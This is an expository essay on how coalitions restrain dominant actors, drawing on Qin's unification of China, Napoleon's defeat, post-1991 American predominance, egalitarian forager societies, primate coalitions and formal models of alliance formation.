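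However, there have been only a few leading sea powers, and they had other things in common. Britain and the United States, for example, were both separated by water from most of their rivals and rich enough to pay allies. Either advantage might explain part of the difference.

### How Qin conquered its rivals

Ancient China shows that coalitions can work for centuries and then fail. *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (Hui, 2004) compares the Chinese states of 656–221 BC with the European states of 1495–1815. For more than three centuries, every Chinese state that tried to dominate the others failed. An alliance led by the state of Qi stopped Chu in 656 BC, and another alliance crushed Qi in 284 BC. But by 221 BC, Qin had conquered all six main rivals.

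Qin started out weaker than the other great powers. From 356 BC its rulers introduced universal conscription, gave land to all registered men and taxed away most of what these men produced above subsistence. The rulers also replaced nobles with appointed officials, whose authority reached down to individual households.

Before these reforms, Qin started 11 of the 161 wars that involved a great power. Afterwards it started 51 of 95, and won 47 of those 51. Its rivals formed an alliance against it only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances, and the other three beat Qin but did not stop its rise.

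Qin's rivals were slow to recognize the danger. Qi looked more threatening for decades, and Qin did not catch up with it until 288 BC. Qin then helped direct the other states' balancing efforts at Qi. After an alliance crushed Qi, Qin was clearly the main threat, but by then most of the others were too weak to stop it. The six rivals also attacked each other in 27 of the 95 wars, and Qin often invaded a state that was already at war.

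Qin also chose its pace carefully. It first took pieces of nearby land and used them as bases for the next advance, so no single step looked decisive. In 236 BC it switched to rapid conquest, after the adviser Li Si had warned the king that if he kept advancing slowly, the other states might recover and form another alliance. The last six states fell between 230 and 221 BC.

Bribery and deceit helped Qin throughout. In 312 BC, it faced an alliance between Qi and Chu, the two strongest states. Qin offered Chu's king 600 *li* of land to leave the alliance, but handed over only six after he left. Chu attacked in revenge and lost heavily, and Qi did not intervene.

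The courts of rival states sometimes brought down the people best placed to oppose Qin. In 247 BC an alliance led by a general from Wei defeated Qin. Qin then bribed officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king dismissed him, and the alliance, which had depended on him, dissolved. Bribing these officials was much cheaper than bribing a whole state.

By 257 BC, Qin held about half of the territory, and Hui judges that the other six states could no longer match its strength even together. Qin's defeat ten years later suggests that it was not yet safe. Still, its rivals had not stopped it at half, although the survival models predict that they would. Hui argues that they wanted to survive but no longer had the means to resist. Qin killed large numbers of captured and defeated soldiers so that its enemies could not rebuild. Han and Wei became so demoralized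 that they gave up land without a fight, which made Qin stronger still.

### Why Napoleon failed

Revolutionary France introduced reforms much like Qin's, including conscription, direct rule and promotion by merit. Napoleon used the resulting army to conquer much of Europe, and he was skilled at isolating his opponents.

Napoleon's dealings with Prussia are an example. Prussia stayed out of the war in 1805 while Napoleon defeated Austria and Russia at Austerlitz. He then gave Prussia the German state of Hanover in return for an alliance. The next year he offered to return Hanover to Britain, whose king had ruled it. Prussia learned of the offer and went to war with France, but it was too late to fight alongside Austria, and Napoleon destroyed most of the Prussian army within weeks.

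Hui points to several differences that helped Napoleon's opponents. The first is that they recognized the threat sooner than Qin's rivals did. Qin had copied and improved on reforms that other Chinese states already knew, so its rise seemed unremarkable for decades. The French Revolution was so new and radical that other governments saw France as a threat at once.

Napoleon also moved too fast to absorb what he conquered. Qin could turn a defeated state into new prefectures because Chinese states already had officials and tax systems that it could take over. European governments had less administrative capacity. In Spain, disbanded soldiers fought a guerrilla war against the occupation.

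Finally, Napoleon depended on allies who could change sides. They supplied half of the roughly 600,000 troops, and half of the other resources, for his invasion of Russia in 1812. Qin's king also raised 600,000 men against Chu, but all of them came from Qin, even though France alone may have had more people than all the Chinese states together. Napoleon could not treat defeated enemies as brutally as Qin did, because he might need them as partners. Prussia, Austria and Russia could therefore rebuild their armies quickly after turning against him.

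In Europe, the coalition against France had the most money to offer. Britain could borrow cheaply and used its wealth to draw allies away from France. In the Treaty of Chaumont in March 1814, Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field and to make no separate peace, and Britain promised the others £5 million for the year. These terms addressed the two usual problems of coalitions, free-riding and desertion, although no court could enforce them.

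Scholars disagree about how much credit the coalition deserves for Napoleon's defeat. Some argue that states balanced only weakly against him, often joining him or staying neutral, and that he defeated himself by expanding too far. Hui replies that anyone who wants to rule everything must eventually attack neutrals and former partners, so what matters is how and when they do it. Both explanations probably apply, since Napoleon's disaster in Russia gave Prussia and Austria the chance to change sides.

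Hui also doubts that coalitions explain why no state had dominated Europe earlier. France and the Habsburgs, the first contenders, hired expensive mercenaries, borrowed at ruinous rates and sold public offices. They were constantly close to bankruptcy and could rarely hold what they won. Some of the coalitions that Levy and Thompson counted may therefore have faced leading states that would have failed anyway.

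### The United States after 1991

The end of the Cold War left the United States far stronger than any other state, yet no military alliance formed against it. *Unrest Assured* (Monteiro, 2011) reports that the United States accounted for nearly half of the world's military spending and had an ocean-going navy superior to all others combined. Its budget for military research alone equalled 80 percent of China's entire defence spending.

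Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that the United States was too strong for other states to balance against. An alliance of weaker states would have been expensive and hard to coordinate, and would still have been weaker than a single state with the same total resources. Geography made balancing even harder because the other major powers lie in or near Europe and Asia, so any that armed itself against the United States would have alarmed its neighbours first.

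Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks developed this argument in *World Out of Balance* (2008). According to Stuenkel's *Book review* (2015), they held that constraints on the leading state weaken once power is concentrated beyond a certain threshold. In Europe, by contrast, opposition grew as the leader became stronger. If both findings hold, a dominant state is in most danger at intermediate strength. The same pattern appears in Acemoglu and colleagues' theory, where a fourth agent with ten units loses everything but one with 13 rules alone.

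The political scientist Stephen Walt gave a different reason in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), arguing that states balance against threats and not simply against power. A state's threat depends on its total power, distance, ability to attack and apparent intentions. During the Cold War, most of the other rich industrial countries sided with the United States, the stronger superpower, against the Soviet Union, which was closer to many of them and had a large army in Europe. This fits Walt's theory better than a rule that states oppose whoever is strongest.

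On this view, other states tolerated American predominance because the United States was far away and did not seem to want their territory. But intentions are hard to measure in advance, and it is easy to call a state threatening afterwards because others opposed it. Hui also objects that if powerful states generally use their opportunities to expand, power is itself a threat, and the distinction between power and threat loses most of its value.

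Levy and Thompson add a third explanation, that the United States is a sea power and coalitions against sea powers have always been rare. All three explanations predict little balancing in the 1990s, so we can't tell which is right from the absence of a coalition. They differ more in what they predict would cause a coalition to form.

| Explanation | Why no coalition formed | What should make one more likely |
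|---|---|---|
| Wohlforth | The United States was too strong | A large fall in its share of power |
| Walt | It did not seem threatening enough | More aggressive behaviour |
| Levy and Thompson | It was a sea power | An attempt to conquer other great powers' territory |

The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 seemed to test Walt's view. Some scholars argued that other states responded with "soft balancing", meaning that they tried to restrain the United States without forming a military alliance. Kaufman and colleagues cite critics who considered these attempts ordinary diplomatic friction. The theory can hardly be disproved if scholars count every disagreement as balancing.

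In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Nexon (2009) would include some less traditional forms of balancing in the definition but drop the labels "hard" and "soft". Even with this broader definition, Nexon finds growing evidence against the idea that states naturally return to a balance of power.

A dominant state might also avoid opposition by letting its rivals prosper. Monteiro, in *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, argues that the United States can keep its military lead only if it accommodates the economic growth of its main competitors, especially China. It must also stay militarily engaged around the world, which Monteiro expects to lead to frequent wars. But a competitor that is free to grow may later be able to pay for a military strong enough to end that lead.

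Scholars have more recently disputed whether the United States is still in this position. In 2023 Brooks and Wohlforth wrote that it remained well above China in power and that the world was neither bipolar nor multipolar. In a reply published by the Cato Institute, the political scientist Joshua Shifrinson agreed that the United States was still the strongest country but called single-power dominance "an artifact of the past".

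They disagree partly because they measure power differently. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* (Motin, 2024) counts mainly existing military forces, treats wealth and population only as inputs, and considers navies only where they affect the balance being studied. By this standard, today's great powers are China, Russia and the United States. A measure that gives more weight to technology puts the United States further ahead.

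*The Rise and Decline of U.S. Hegemony In Evolutionary Perspective* (Chase-Dunn and Zhai, 2025) places the United States in a recurring sequence in which one state rises above the others it interacts with and later declines. A state may thus lose its dominance without a coalition defeating it.

### What the historical record leaves out

There are few independent cases. The Greek states appear in Kaufman and colleagues' book as opponents of both Persia and Rome, and two of its eight studies concern Rome. Hui wrote both the article on China and the book's chapter on it, so the two are not separate evidence. A theory with several conditions, such as distance, administration and visibility, can fit so few cases in many ways.

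The studies also disagree on what counts as success for a dominant state. Qin removed every rival, while a hegemon as Kaufman and colleagues define it may leave many states in place and control only their foreign policy. The United States after 1991 had great military superiority but did not control the foreign policy of Russia or China. If the standard for dominance is low, coalitions have a worse record, because more states count as having become dominant without a coalition stopping them.

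The threat of a coalition may also work without leaving a trace in the historical record. A strong state that expects others to unite against it may never try to dominate them, so historians find neither an attempt nor an alliance. Weak states that expect to lose may likewise submit without forming an alliance. Peace between a strong state and its neighbours can therefore mean either that the threat of a coalition deterred the strong state or that its neighbours were too afraid to form one.

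### Levelling coalitions among people

Small groups provide many more cases. Individually weaker members sometimes combine to limit what the strongest can take, forming what biologists call a levelling coalition. The coalition need not remove the strongest member or put anyone else in its place.

In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm collected reports from 48 small societies, many of them nomadic foragers, of groups acting together against anyone who tried to dominate them. Boehm argued that these societies were equal because their members worked to keep them so. People began by criticising and ridiculing the person, then ignored the person's orders, and in serious cases expelled, abandoned or killed them.

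The mild sanctions may be the most important ones, because they work before anyone has become dangerous. The anthropologist Richard Lee reported that !Kung foragers in the Kalahari insult the meat that a successful hunter brings home. They told Lee that a young man who kills a lot of meat may come to think of himself as a chief. The insults are meant to keep him modest, and they take almost no effort and no fighting.

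Lee also described how a community killed /Twi, a man who had killed three people. Its members ambushed him in daylight and shot him with poisoned arrows. After he died, the men and women all stabbed his body with spears. They shared responsibility for the killing, so his relatives had nobody in particular to blame.

Weapons make such coalitions easier. The anthropologist James Woodburn pointed out that among the Hadza of Tanzania, any man can kill another with a poisoned arrow, from ambush or in his sleep. Physical strength therefore gives little protection. Foragers also live close together, know each other well and talk constantly, so they can easily find out who else is angry.

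Boehm looked for societies known to be egalitarian, so the survey is better evidence of how groups restrain the strong than of how often they do so. Some foragers, such as those of the northwest coast of North America, had chiefs and slaves. The equality Boehm described was also mainly among adult men and did not always extend to women.

### Coalitions among other primates

Other primates form coalitions too, but these often replace one dominant animal with another. The primatologist Frans de Waal described a case at Arnhem Zoo in *Chimpanzee Politics* (1982). In 1976 a male named Luit displaced the leader, Yeroen. Yeroen then helped a younger male, Nikkie, become leader. Nikkie needed Yeroen's support to stay in power, and Yeroen mated more often than he had under Luit.

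Yeroen chose the partner who depended on him more, much as the weaker players did in the board game with strengths of 4, 3 and 2. The alliance broke down in 1980, and Luit returned to the top for about ten weeks. Nikkie and Yeroen then attacked him together one night, and he died of his injuries. A dominant animal was still in danger after its rivals had fallen out, because they could reunite.

The primatologist Toshisada Nishida saw a similar contest among wild chimpanzees in Tanzania. A third male repeatedly switched his support between the two strongest males, and gained access to females while both needed his help. This suggests that life in a zoo doesn't fully explain the pattern at Arnhem, but both cases involve only a few males.

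Coalitions among male baboons are often closer to levelling. Two males of middle or low rank may together drive a higher-ranking male away from a fertile female. He loses a chance to mate but usually keeps his rank. The coalition needs to win only a brief fight over one prize, so its members have less to fear from each other afterwards than states do when they divide a conquered rival.

### When levelling coalitions form

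In *A Model for Leveling Coalitions Among Primate Males*, Pandit and van Schaik (2003) set out two conditions for such a coalition. It must be feasible, meaning that its members can beat their target together. It must also be profitable for every member, since an animal will stay out if its gain doesn't make up for the risk of injury.

Suppose males feed or mate in order of rank, each takes the same fraction of what the males above him leave, and their fighting ability is proportional to what they get. If the fraction is 0.3, the top male gets 30 percent, the second 21 and the third 15, so the second and third can beat the top male together. If it is 0.4, the second and third have only 38 percent against his 40 and need the fourth as well. If it is 0.6, the top male is predominant: he gets more than all the others combined, so no coalition against him is feasible.

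Levelling is therefore easiest where the strongest member is only moderately dominant, and it becomes impossible in the most unequal groups. This pattern fits what Boehm found among people, where weapons reduced differences in strength and early sanctions stopped them from growing. It also suggests that a group that loses its equality may struggle to regain it.

In Pandit and van Schaik's model, animals form a coalition if they gain more from it than they lose. *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution* (Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose, 2008) instead simulates individuals who don't plan. Each has some affinity, or goodwill, toward every other. When two individuals fight over a resource, others who notice may help one side, depending on their affinities. Affinity then rises between individuals who fought on the same side and falls between opponents, and all affinities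 slowly fade.

Alliances often appeared suddenly once conditions passed a certain point. They were more likely when groups were larger, and when individuals noticed more of each other's fights, were more willing to join in and were better at persuading others to help. Affinities also had to last long enough to build up. When the young inherited their parents' friends and enemies, an alliance of the whole group could form within a few generations.

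The model was designed to explain how human ancestors might have moved from ape-like hierarchies to equality. It has not been tested against a record of that change, which happened long before writing. In the model, alliances begin to grow once rivals pass a threshold. A dominant agent might keep its rivals below that threshold if they rarely see each other's conflicts with it or soon forget who helped them. If they do pass it, alliances may grow too quickly for the dominant agent to stop them, because a group close to forming an alliance can look much like one that never will.
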